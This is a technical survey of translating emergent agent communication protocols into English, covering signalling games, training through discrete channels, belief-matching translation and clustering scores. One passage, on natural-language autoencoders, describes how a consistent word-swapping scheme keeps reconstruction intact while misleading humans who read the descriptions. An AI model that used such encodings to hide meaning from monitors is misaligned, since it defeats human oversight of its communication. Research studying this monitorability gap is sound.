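# Translating emergent agent protocols into natural language

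## How agents invent messages, and what a translator has to work with

Emergent communication is the study of messages that artificial agents, usually neural networks, develop for themselves. The agents share a task that one of them cannot do without information from the other. They have a channel for passing it on, but nobody tells them what to send. Communicating earns them reward, so over many rounds of training they settle on a system of messages, called an emergent protocol. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications on the subject. Early work used small hand-built simulations, and the field took its present shape between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from reward instead of from correct answers.

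Agents develop an emergent protocol only for their own use, so it comes with no grammar or dictionary. A message may be the number 7 or a string of fourteen numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, compare reading such a protocol to linguistic fieldwork with "an alien race", where even the universals of human language may not hold. An observer does not know where one "word" stops and the next begins, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts. Progress has been slow, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the task as requiring a lot of manual analysis.

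### One round of the game

Most of this research uses a referential game, in which a sender sees a target and sends a message, and a receiver must pick the target from a set that also contains other candidates, called distractors. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) still calls the game a standard benchmark, and according to *GlossoGen* (2026), researchers now have large language models play it too.

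Many later experiments copy the version in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016). It uses 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each. Each round randomly selects two concepts, say dog and car, a photograph of each, and one of the two photographs as the target. An image-recognition network trained beforehand turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The sender receives both lists, always with the target first, and sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two images in random order, and points at one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if it points at the target and 0 otherwise.

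At the start, the symbols have no established use. Suppose the target is a dog, the sender happens to emit symbol 7, and the receiver happens to point at the dog. Training then makes the sender slightly more likely to emit 7 for dog-like targets, and the receiver slightly more likely to choose a dog-like picture when it receives a 7. Each network's habit makes the other's succeed more often. If the first lucky round had paired symbol 7 with a car, the same process would have pushed both networks toward using 7 for cars.

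After 50,000 training games, the pairs succeeded in 99 or 100% of test rounds with every design, but they did not need a large vocabulary to do so. One type of sender, with a built-in tendency to compare the two images feature by feature, used up to 58 of the 100 available symbols. A more generic sender used two and won 99% of the time. Two symbols can be enough when there is only one distractor to rule out, and the payoff does not depend on having a word for "dog".

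Havrylov and Titov (2017) made the game harder in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. Their sender could string together up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and their receiver faced 127 distractors. The sender saw only the target, so it had to describe that picture in a way that would work against distractors in general. A sender that sees both pictures can instead describe the difference between them (perhaps "the brighter one"), and a translator with a record of only the target would then have a poor guide to what the message was for.

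### Why any consistent code will do

The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how words could acquire meaning without people first using words to agree on what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his view of a convention as an arbitrary and self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It perpetuates itself because nobody gains by deviating alone, and it is arbitrary because a different regularity would also have worked, just as driving on the left works where everyone does it.

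In Lewis's signalling game the world is in one of several states, the sender observes the state and sends a signal, and the receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, lists every strategy for the smallest case, with two states and two signals. Let the states be "dog" and "car", equally likely, and the signals A and B. The sender has four possible rules and the receiver has four, so there are sixteen pairs. Their average payoffs are easy to work out:

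| Sender's rule | A: pick dog, B: pick car | A: pick car, B: pick dog | Always pick dog | Always pick car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: A, car: B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Dog: B, car: A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs are perfect. Signal A goes with dogs in one and with cars in the other. Lewis called perfect pairs signalling systems. Nothing about the signal A favours either pair, and an observer who knows only that the players always win cannot tell which one they are using. With three states and three signals there are six perfect pairs, and with ten of each there are 3,628,800.

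The point still applies when machines write English. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, studies a pair of models, one that describes a language model's internal state in English and one that rebuilds the state from that description. Swapping the words of every description according to a fixed scheme does not change the quality of the reconstruction, as long as the second model undoes the swap. Denamganaï proves that this holds for every reconstruction score. But a person who reads the descriptions at face value would then read different claims.

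A pair can also settle on an imperfect code. In a pooling equilibrium the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, and neither can do better by changing alone. With three or more states, pooling can also be partial. In one of Skyrms's examples the sender uses signal 3 for state 1, signal 1 for both state 2 and state 3, and never uses signal 2. The accurate translation of signal 1 is therefore "state 2 or state 3". Skyrms studies how such codes arise using the replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. The model is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. He reports that two equally likely states lead almost always to a signalling system, but that with unequal probabilities, or with three states, a sizeable share of starting points leads to complete or partial pooling.

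Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, take the informational content of a signal to be the list of each state's probability given that signal. If the three states were initially equally likely, signal 1 has the content (0, ½, ½). This list is close to what translators of agent messages call the listener belief, which is the probability distribution over what the sender saw, given the message and what the listener sees.

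### Training through a discrete channel

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the final error. Discrete symbols block this calculation. A small change to a sender's weights usually leaves its symbol the same, and a slightly larger change makes it jump to another, so backpropagation cannot trace the receiver's error back to the sender's weights.

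One way round the obstacle is to let the sender transmit a continuous vector, a list of real numbers, instead of symbols. Backpropagation can then run straight through the channel. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the vector amounts to one more layer inside a single large network, in effect giving each agent access to the other's internal states. Strictly, "neuralese" means messages of this kind, though people also use the word for any learned machine code they cannot read. The practice is growing, and *The Latent Space* (2026) surveys language-model agents that pass each other internal vectors in place of text. Discrete symbols keep the agents separate, and they resemble human words at least in that there is a countable set of them to translate. The border between continuous and discrete messages is not quite sharp. *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*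 (2020) describes agents with a continuous channel whose messages became discrete even though no rule required it.

For researchers who want discrete symbols there are two common methods. REINFORCE, the older one, works by trial and error. The sender treats its output as a set of probabilities, draws a message at random from them, and waits for the payoff. If the payoff beats the recent average, training raises the probability of that message for that input; if it falls short, training lowers it. In symbols, the sender's weights move on average along

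(R − b) · ∇ log p(m | t)

where R is the payoff, b the running average, m the message, t the target, and ∇ log p(m | t) the direction in weight space that makes m more probable. When a pair wins half its rounds, a win pushes with strength +½ and a loss with strength −½. The estimate is unbiased, so that over enough rounds it points the right way. It is also very noisy, because each round tests one message and reveals nothing about the others, and with 10,000 symbols and 14 places there are up to 10⁵⁶ of them.

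Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced, replaces the jump with a smooth slope. It starts from a known trick: add a random number of a certain kind (Gumbel noise) to the logarithm of each symbol's probability, choose the symbol with the highest total, and the result is an exact random draw. Choosing the highest is the step that blocks backpropagation, so the method puts a soft version in its place:

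y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here p_i is the probability of symbol i, g_i is its noise, and τ is a "temperature". The output is a blend of symbols with weights that sum to one. With two symbols whose noisy totals differ by 1, the higher one gets 73% of the blend at τ = 1 and over 99.99% at τ = 0.1, which is almost a discrete choice. Lowering the temperature brings the output closer to a single symbol but makes the training signals more erratic.

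A sender can pack far more information into a blend of symbols than into one symbol, which causes problems when the blends are taken away. When Havrylov and Titov trained agents with blends and then tested them with real symbols, success fell by up to 20%. They instead used the "straight-through" variant, in which the receiver always gets a real symbol and only the backward calculation uses the blend. Its training signal is biased, but REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge. REINFORCE did better when messages had only one symbol. The straight-through agents also developed many different messages for the same content, and more of them as messages grew longer, so anyone compiling a dictionary of such a protocol has to expect synonyms.

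### What the translator may have in hand

Because the symbols are arbitrary, a translator needs evidence beyond their form to work out what they mean. The best evidence is a log that pairs each message with the input that caused it, including any distractors the sender saw. Human descriptions of the same inputs, such as captions or category labels, can then be matched with the messages, like the two sides of a bilingual text.

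Sometimes the agents are still available, and a researcher can run experiments on them. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) gives a small, complete example. The sender described images of handwritten digits using two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the receiver had to redraw the image rather than pick it from a set of candidates. After training, the researchers fed all 100 possible messages to the receiver and examined its drawings. The first symbol mostly determined which digit appeared. The second sometimes had no effect and sometimes changed the style; after a first symbol of 7, it set the angle at which a digit 1 leaned. Nobody could test 10⁵⁶ messages this way, so with longer messages researchers have to choose which ones to try.

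At worst, the translator has only the messages and must rely on which symbols are frequent and which occur together. In the game of dogs and cars, these patterns don't help, because A and B each appear half the time under either perfect code. They are more informative in a larger protocol about a world where some things occur more often than others, provided that human text about a similar world shows similar patterns.

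The main translation methods differ in how much of this they require. Two of them are belief matching, which translates a message into the human phrase that produces the most similar belief in a listener, and probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a human concept from a message.

| Method | Inputs behind the messages | Human material | Working agents |
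|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the images that trigger each symbol | Yes | Category labels, for a score | No |
| Noise test (agents play with random noise images) | Noise replaces them | None | Yes |
| Probes | Yes, to attach labels | Concept labels | No |
| Dictionary of message parts | Yes | Concept labels or descriptions | Only to send messages back |
| Belief matching | Yes | Phrases people use in the same situations | Helpful, to estimate how likely each message is |
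| Machine translation with paired examples | To form the pairs | Sentences about the same inputs | No |
| Machine translation without pairs | No | Any large body of comparable text | No |

Three measures recur in this work. The chance level of a game is the success rate of a receiver that guesses without the message. It is 50% with one distractor and 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, with the 127 distractors in Havrylov and Titov's game. If some targets are more common than others, a receiver can beat blind guessing by always choosing the most common kind, so the best payoff without signals, which Shea and colleagues use as their baseline, is a fairer comparison. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing, such as the message, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the target. It is one bit for both perfect codes in the dog-and-car game and zero for pooling, so it shows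 that a message carries information about the target but not what that information is. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q, as the average under P of log(P/Q). It is zero when the two are identical and generally changes if P and Q are swapped.

Some researchers hope to learn more from translation than what a given pair of agents is sending. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as John Wentworth states it, is that most human concepts are compact summaries of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it, and that many kinds of cognitive architecture converge on roughly the same concepts. If that is right, agents that learn from photographs and reward should often develop categories that people already have words for, and their messages should translate briefly and well. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025)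 begins with the question of when robust translation is possible between agents with different internal concepts.

Lewis's game fixes the states in advance, so it does not settle the matter. The players choose which signal goes with "dog", but the game already separates dogs from cars. In the image game, the agents have to settle on both a way of sorting the pictures and labels for the groups, and the payoff determines neither. A translator with a good enough log can work out arbitrary labels, but has a harder problem if the groups match nothing that people have a word for.

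## Choosing what counts as a correct translation, and matching listener beliefs

Even with a complete log of an emergent protocol's messages, the situations that caused them, and what people wrote in the same situations, it isn't obvious which English phrase correctly translates a given message. Ordinary machine translation mostly avoids this problem because a good translation is one that resembles those bilingual people have already produced, but nobody is bilingual in English and an emergent protocol.

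Early studies translated messages by grouping the situations that triggered similar ones and labelling the groups by hand. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, instead proposed an explicit rule, belief matching. Two other rules sound just as reasonable, but all three can give different translations of the same message.

### Co-occurrence, belief and action

The simplest rule is to translate an agent's message as the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends it. Statistical machine translation works in roughly this way, by co-occurrence. The rule works poorly when two speakers in the same situation talk about different things. If two cars approach a crossing and cannot see each other, for example, one driver might report exact coordinates at every step, while another might speak up only when entering or leaving the crossing. In the slides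 for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues show an agent whose message amounts to "moving (0,3)→(1,4)" next to a person who says "in the intersection". Both are true at that moment, so co-occurrence pairs them, but the person's phrase doesn't tell the listener where in the crossing the car is or which way it is heading.

The other two rules compare how a phrase and the original message affect the listener. Under the belief rule, the phrase is correct if both lead the listener to assign the same probabilities to what the sender might have seen. Under the action rule, it is correct if both lead the listener to do the same thing.

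These can conflict, as a small example from the paper shows. A sender sees one of three shapes, and the receiver must pull the lever, "large" or "small", that matches the shape's size. One language has a name for each shape. The other has only two words, "few" and "many", for the number of sides. "Few" fits only one shape, which is large. "Many" fits a small shape and the hexagon, which is large. The problem is to translate "hexagon" into the two-word language.

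| Word the listener gets | Belief: few-sided shape | Belief: small many-sided shape | Belief: hexagon | Chance of the right lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hexagon" (original) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "many" | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The belief rule gives "many" because it is true, though vague, whereas the action rule gives "few", which is false but leads the listener to the right lever every time.

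Andreas and colleagues chose to match listeners' beliefs. They grant that the action rule would be natural if the only aim were to let people and agents work together, but they also wanted people to form true beliefs about how the agents work and which abstractions they use. Anyone who read "few" in a log of hexagons would form false ones. The action rule is also tied to a single task. If the levers referred to the number of sides instead of the size, "few" would fail for every hexagon. When two messages produce exactly the same belief, each possible act has the same expected payoff after either message, whatever the payoffs are, so the translation still works in untried games.

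Philosophers of signalling make a related distinction. Shea and colleagues contrast a signal's informational content, which is the list of probabilities that the belief rule uses, with its functional content. Functional content depends on the states in which acting on the signal is beneficial and so keeps the signal in use. Their example is the vervet monkey's snake alarm call, which sends other monkeys running for the trees. If nine calls in ten are false alarms, the informational content is 90% "no snake", but the functional content is still "snake!", because responding to the call helps the monkeys only when there is a snake.

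They also point out that informational content would be unchanged if the receiver always took the worst possible action. Belief matching has the same limitation because it works out the listener belief from the sender's habits alone, so it can produce a good translation of a message that the receiver ignores.

The belief rule also has trouble with orders. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes a 2011 model by Zollman in which a sender has to get two receivers to do different things. In one stable arrangement, the sender gives both receivers the same signal, which identifies the state of the world, and each receiver responds in its own way. In another, the two receivers get different signals, and each signal goes with one act. Signal 1 then always leads to act 1, but it goes to the first receiver in one state and to the second receiver in the other. If the states are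 equally likely, a translator whose log does not record who received what will find signal 1 equally often in both. Belief matching would treat the signal as meaningless, while the action rule would correctly translate it as "do act 1". The driving game is open to the same problem, since the candidate phrases on the slides include both "going north", which is a report, and "after you", which is closer to a request.

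### From a message to a belief

To match beliefs, a translator has to calculate them. Let x be what the sender saw, c what the listener sees, and m the message. Before the message arrives, the listener gives each possible x the probability p(x | c). Bayes' rule then gives the belief after the message:

β(x | m, c) = p(m | x) · p(x | c) / Σ_x′ p(m | x′) · p(x′ | c)

The only part that depends on the language is p(m | x), the probability that a speaker who has seen x will produce m. This probability comes from the sender network for an agent's message and from records of what people say for an English phrase. In both cases, the result is a set of probabilities over the same situations, so the translator can compare a vector of 64 numbers with the word "teal" even though nobody has paired them.

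In this example, three shades of blue are equally likely, and the listener has no other information. The first three columns below give, for each shade, the probability that a speaker who sees it will use the message or word.

| | Shade 1 | Shade 2 | Shade 3 | Belief after hearing it | Co-occurrence with the message | KL divergence from the message's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | – | – |
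| "blue" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "teal" | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.833, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

The belief in shade 1 after the agent's message is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.818, so the shade is number 1 about 82% of the time when the agent sends this message. A person looking at the same shade would call it "teal" with probability 0.818 × 0.3 + 0.182 × 0.03, or 0.25, and "blue" with probability 0.60, so co-occurrence gives "blue" as the translation.

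But people call all three shades "blue", so hearing the word doesn't change the listener's belief about which shade is meant. "Teal" is fairly rare even for shade 1, but people use it ten times as often for that shade as for the others, and the agent's message is nine times as likely for shade 1 as for the others. "Teal" and the agent's message therefore lead the listener to almost the same belief, so belief matching chooses "teal" as the translation.

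Only ratios like these matter. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026), a mathematical work on when two texts carry the same information, includes the general result that two observations lead to the same belief, from every prior belief that rules out no state, if and only if their probabilities across the states are proportional. A word that people used with probabilities 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01 would therefore match the agent's message perfectly, even though someone looking at shade 1 would use it less than one time in ten.

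### Scoring the phrases

The last column of the table uses KL divergence with natural logarithms, taken from the agent's belief to the phrase's belief. For "teal" it is

0.818 · ln(0.818/0.833) + 2 · 0.091 · ln(0.091/0.083) ≈ −0.0150 + 0.0158 = 0.0008.

The divergence depends on the order of the two beliefs. Suppose people used "turquoise" half the time for shade 1 and never for the other two. A listener who heard it would be certain of shade 1. The agent's message leaves an 18% chance of another shade, so the divergence from the agent's belief to the listener's is infinite. In the opposite order, it would be only 0.20. The method therefore heavily penalizes translations that rule out something the agent's message left possible, and penalizes vague ones less.

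In a real game the listener also sees something, usually the candidates, and the same message can be informative in one context and useless in another. Andreas and colleagues therefore score a phrase w by its average divergence over contexts:

q(m, w) = Σ_x,c p(x, c | m, w) · KL( β(· | m, c) ‖ β(· | w, c) )

The weights are proportional to p(x, c) · p(m | x) · p(w | x), so a situation counts more when both the agent's message and the human phrase are likely in it. The translation of m is the phrase with the lowest q.

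In the example, the listener sees two of the shades, one of which is the target. If shade 1 is among them, the listener assigns it a probability of 0.90 after the agent's message, 0.91 after "teal" and 0.50 after "blue". If the listener sees shades 2 and 3, they are equally likely after the message or either word, so both words get a perfect score of zero. Such a context is a poor test of a translation's quality, and the weights limit its influence to 9% of the total for "blue" and 1% for "teal". The final scores are about 0.33 for "blue" and 0.0005 for "teal".

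With three shades the sum is easy. With photographs or road maps there are far too many situations to go through, so the method uses a sample:

1. Draw a situation from the game at random, giving what the sender saw and what the listener sees.
2. Draw distractors, which here are other things the sender might have seen, given what the listener sees.
3. For the true situation and its distractors, work out how likely the agent's message is in each, and how likely the human phrase is in each.
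4. Turn the two sets of numbers into beliefs over this short list, and calculate the KL divergence between them.
5. Average the results over many situations, repeat for every phrase on a fixed list, and keep the phrase with the lowest score.

Step 3 is difficult because the agents in these experiments sent continuous vectors of 64 numbers. The same vector almost never appears twice, so counting how often it occurs in each situation doesn't work. During training, the researchers had added random noise to the channel, which spreads each situation's message over a range of nearby vectors. A translator can then estimate how likely a given vector would have been in another situation. The message also depended on the agent's memory of earlier steps, so the researchers trained a second network to predict it from the current observation alone. Another small network predicted how likely people were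 to use each phrase on the list in a given situation.

The lists were short and simple. For colours, the researchers took every word that appeared at least five times in the data. For birds, they took the 50 most frequent two-word phrases, and for driving, every message players sent more than three times.

### What the two propositions guarantee

The first proposition in Andreas and colleagues shows that matching beliefs limits how much reward a listener can lose by acting on a translation, although the hexagon example might suggest that it gives up on getting the right action. The proposition assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the two players see and what the listener does, and that the listener is rational, meaning they pick the act with the highest expected reward given their belief. If the score of a translation is at most D, a listener who hears the translation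 earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original.

The proof goes through the total variation distance between two beliefs, which is the most that they can disagree about the probability of any event. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality shows that this distance is on average at most √(D/2). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other changes the expected reward of any act by no more than the distance. The argument makes the replacement twice. It first values the original listener's act using the translated belief, under which the act that the new listener chooses must look at least as good. It then values that new act using the original belief. Twice √(D/2) is √(2D). (The printed proof weights contexts in one line by how often they go with the two messages and in a later line by how often they occur at all, so strictly it needs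 these to agree.)

For "teal", with D at 0.0008, the loss is at most 0.04. If the listener's task is to name the shade, the actual loss is zero, since they would choose shade 1 after either the message or the word. The bound rises to 0.2 when D is 0.02 and to 1 when D is 0.5. Since 1 is the whole range of possible rewards, the proposition guarantees nothing once D reaches 0.5. D is almost exactly 0.5 for "blue". Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives a D of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the listener loses half the reward. The proposition is therefore useful only when the best available translation is a close match.

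The second proposition concerns people who play in different ways. Suppose 95% of people describe hue and call both candidates "blue", while the other 5% describe lightness and say "dark" or "light". An agent sends one signal for the darker candidate and another for the lighter. Co-occurrence translates both signals as "blue". Belief matching translates the first signal as "dark", however rare the word is, because the two produce exactly the same belief, with a divergence of zero against 0.69 for "blue". In general, if different groups of people use entirely different phrases, and only one group's phrases match the agent's messages exactly, belief matching will translate every message into that group's phrases.

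This is probably the strongest argument for the method, since there is no reason to expect an agent to favour the strategy that most people favour. But the proposition assumes that the probabilities are known, and in practice they come from a finite record. If people said "teal" ten times for shade 1 and once for shade 2, a single further use for shade 2 would cut the ratio from ten to five. The list of phrases also has a cut-off, so a strategy that came up only three times among the driving messages would never have been a candidate.

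### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In two of them, both players saw a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the sender had to get the listener to pick the target. The colour names came from a survey by the webcomic *xkcd*, and the bird phrases came from written descriptions of a standard collection of bird photographs.

The third was the driving game, in which two cars had to reach their goals on a small grid without colliding, and neither could see the other. To learn what people would say, the researchers paid pairs of online workers to play. The workers read that they were driving in thick fog and could send messages of one to three words. They played 382 games on five road layouts and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. The researchers kept 100 games for testing.

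In the main test, a listener received a translated message and two situations, and had to guess which of them the sender had been in. For translations into English, the listener was a "model human" rather than a real person. This was a simple statistical model trained on human data to score how well a set of words fits a situation. For translations from human phrases to vectors, the listener was the trained agent. The researchers compared belief matching with a phrase picked at random and with co-occurrence, which they call the direct baseline. The last column below gives the score when the speaker and listener used the same language.

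| Game and direction | Random | Co-occurrence | Belief matching | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Birds, agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving, agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

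Belief matching beat co-occurrence in every row. In the driving game, co-occurrence did worse than chance in both directions. This fits the worry about speakers who talk about different things, since a driving game gives them many more things to talk about than a choice between two colours.

In the colour task, the model human did slightly better with translated messages (0.86) than with real human ones (0.83). *Translating Neuralese* takes this as a sign that the agent had found a more effective strategy than the people in the data, and that the translation preserved it. This may be right, but the comparison is slightly uneven because people in the colour survey named one colour at a time, whereas the agent saw both candidates and could choose its message to tell them apart. People who had seen both might well have chosen better words too.

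Driving was much harder. Translated messages raised the model human's score from 0.50 to 0.57, about a quarter of the way to the 0.77 it reached with human messages. Even the agents scored only 0.85 on each other's messages in this test, so a single message often does not identify the sender's position.

Translation from human phrases to vectors was weaker for colours and birds, and only slightly better for driving. The model human's own scores on human phrases (0.83, 0.77 and 0.77) are a fairer target than the agents' perfect or near-perfect scores with each other, because a listener cannot get more information out of "blue" than the speaker put in. The agent's scores of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.61 look less poor by that comparison, but still fall well short.

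How much these results show about real readers depends on how accurately the model human represents them. The paper reports that it matched real people's judgements 83% of the time on colours and 77% on both birds and driving, which the researchers consider good enough for a proxy. These figures are identical to the model human's scores on human messages in the same three games. That suggests they measure how often it recovered the situation in which a person had written a phrase, rather than how often it agreed with another reader about a translated one. In either case, the proxy is wrong about one time in five when choosing between two options, so differences of two or three points between rows deserve little weight.

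The researchers also tested behaviour in the driving game. They replayed a human driver's recorded actions and messages, translating the messages for an agent driving the other car. The recorded driver could not react to the agent's messages, so this tested translation only from human to agent. The agents earned an average reward of 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.54 with belief matching. Pairs of agents that shared a protocol earned 1.93. The share of games completed was 0.64 with random translations and 0.67 with either of the other methods, so the choice of translation method had little effect on completion.

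The translations give some idea of what the agents were doing. For one pair of birds, the best-scoring phrases were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and for another pair they were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". The researchers conclude that the agent seemed to tell birds apart by coarse features such as size and colour. The translations of one colour message were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple". "Hot" presumably appears because people often write "hot pink" and the list contained only single words.

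### Where the method falls short

Belief matching always returns a translation, even when no phrase fits well, because it picks whichever phrase has the lowest divergence. For example, an agent might use one message often for shades 1 and 3 (with probability 0.9 each) and rarely for shade 2 (0.1). If "blue" and "teal" are the only words available, their divergences are 0.24 and 0.53, so the method gives "blue". The dictionary entry would not show that the agent rarely uses the message for shade 2, which people also call blue. The score of 0.24 is far from zero, which is some sign of a poor match, but readers see it only if the translator prints it next to the phrase. Several phrases can also match equally well. Two phrases that people use in exactly the same situations will always tie, however different their definitions, which is a small instance of what philosophers call the indeterminacy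 of translation.

A longer list would help with the first problem, but searching all possible strings for the best match could produce unreadable translations. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), researchers took ordinary instructions to a language model, such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", and searched for other strings that led the model to nearly the same distribution of outputs, again measured by KL divergence. The strings they found were incoherent, yet they matched the originals more closely than readable reconstructions by GPT-4 did. Here the listener was a language model and the comparison was between outputs, not beliefs about a sender, but in both settings a string can have low divergence and still be unreadable. Belief matching keeps its translations in English by choosing them from a list of phrases that people really use.

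The method also depends on a good model of what people say, including about unusual cases. Collecting the data is slow, and a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, would be a faster way to name the pictures. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that such models agree well with people on typical colours but diverge significantly on less typical ones. They also gave the same colour different names depending on the object it was on. Words like "teal" are most useful for less typical colours, so errors there would do the most harm.

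Testing a translation with two random candidates is also rather lenient. "Large bird" distinguishes a pelican from a wren, but not one gull from another. A description can identify the right target among unrelated alternatives and still fail among similar ones, as Denamganaï found with English descriptions of a language model's internal states.

### Later uses of the criterion

Andreas and Klein, who had helped develop the method, were the first to build on it. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), they trained a pair of networks on a game in which the sender sees up to 20 objects, some of them marked, and the receiver has to identify the marked ones. They also had human descriptions of the same scenes, such as "all green objects that are not a triangle", and a logical version of each description that a computer could apply to any scene.

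Both networks and people did well at this game, and a message and a description that both succeed will pick out the same objects in the original scene even if they mean different things. For example, "the green ones" and "the round ones" are indistinguishable if the green objects there are also the only round ones. Andreas and Klein therefore kept the message fixed, swapped in other scenes, and compared what the receiver selected with what the human description would select. This is a yes-or-no version of the averaging over contexts in *Translating Neuralese*.

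The human description predicted 92% of the receiver's decisions about single objects, compared with 74% for a rival theory that the message simply listed the marked objects, and 50% for guessing. The description and the message agreed on every object in every scene in 35% of cases, against 5% for the rival theory. Andreas and Klein then used the matched messages and descriptions to find pairs of messages whose translations were each other's negation, which they could not have done without a test for sameness of meaning. They fitted a single linear transformation that turned one message in each pair into the other. When they applied it to new messages, it produced the behaviour of the negated description for 97% of objects.

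The more recent *Neural Babel* (UniReps) used the same game with a different kind of translator. The scenes had five objects, and the marked ones followed one of 72 rules, such as "red and circle". The messages were vectors of 12 numbers. Two messages for the same rule were often not very similar, so looking up the nearest known message would have been a poor way to translate. The project instead trained a network to turn a vector directly into a rule of up to three words, using examples labeled with the correct rule. The network produced the exact rule 38% of the time, or 43% if differently worded rules that picked out the same objects also counted as correct.

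Much of the shortfall arose because the translator chose each word separately, and only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules. Of those, 71% picked out the right objects. Belief matching over a fixed list of the 72 rules could not have produced a malformed rule, so the fixed list has an advantage as well as a drawback. The project checked each rule only in the scene that the message came from, where two different rules can pick out the same objects by chance, so the 43% and 71% may overstate the translator's accuracy.

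Andreas and colleagues wrote that they had no parallel data, meaning pairs of agent messages and English sentences. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) nevertheless lists their 2017 belief-matching method among approaches that rely on parallel data, and warns that these may bias the translation. That description fits their co-occurrence baseline, which takes situations that people have labelled and checks what the agent sends in them. Belief matching requires agents and people to have played the same game, and a way to tell which situations are possible in it, but it does not require a message and a phrase from the same round.

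The need for such methods has grown as language-model agents have begun to exchange internal vectors, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes as opaque and needing additional tools to interpret. Andreas and colleagues had suggested that their approach could apply to any pair of networks where one encodes something and the other decodes it. However, the calculation requires a set of situations the sender might have been in, their probabilities, and a record of what people would say in each. A colour game supplies all of this. For an agent halfway through a long task, somebody would have to choose these situations, and the translation would depend on that choice. In the colour game, for example, "blue" and "teal" would both be perfect translations of the agent's message if shade 2 and shade 3 were the only alternatives.

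## Looking at the images that trigger each symbol

Belief matching requires a record of what people say in the agents' situations. The most direct way to translate a symbol requires only a trained sender and a large set of images:

1. Show the sender many images and record the symbol it sends for each.
2. Put all the images that drew the same symbol into one group.
3. Look through each group and name what its images have in common.
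4. Score the groups against categories that people have already given the images.

The name from step 3 serves as the translation, and the score from step 4 is meant to show how far to trust it.

### Purity, and what chance would give

The usual score is purity, the share of items that belong to the majority human category of their group. In the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering*, part of a textbook, the formula is

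purity = (1/N) · Σ_k max_j |ω_k ∩ c_j|

where N is the number of items, ω_k is the set of items grouped under symbol k, and c_j is the set in human category j. Suppose a sender uses two symbols for twenty objects:

| | Animals | Vehicles | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Symbol B | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The majorities are 6 and 5, so purity is 11/20, or 55%. Purity can't fall below 40% here, because any group of ten objects from three categories must contain at least four of one kind. If the ten As and ten Bs are assigned to the objects at random, purity averages 46% and reaches 55% or more in about one shuffle in seven. The example is therefore weak evidence that the symbols are related to animals and vehicles.

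The number of symbols also affects the score. A sender with a separate symbol for every object would score 100%, and so would any shuffle of its symbols. If there were twenty human categories of equal size, a sender with only two symbols could score at most 10%, however sensibly it divided the objects.

The choice of human categories also affects the score. If the categories in the example are "living" and "non-living", the same symbols score 70%, because the majority category now covers 6 of A's images and 8 of B's. But the average for shuffled symbols also rises, to 62%.

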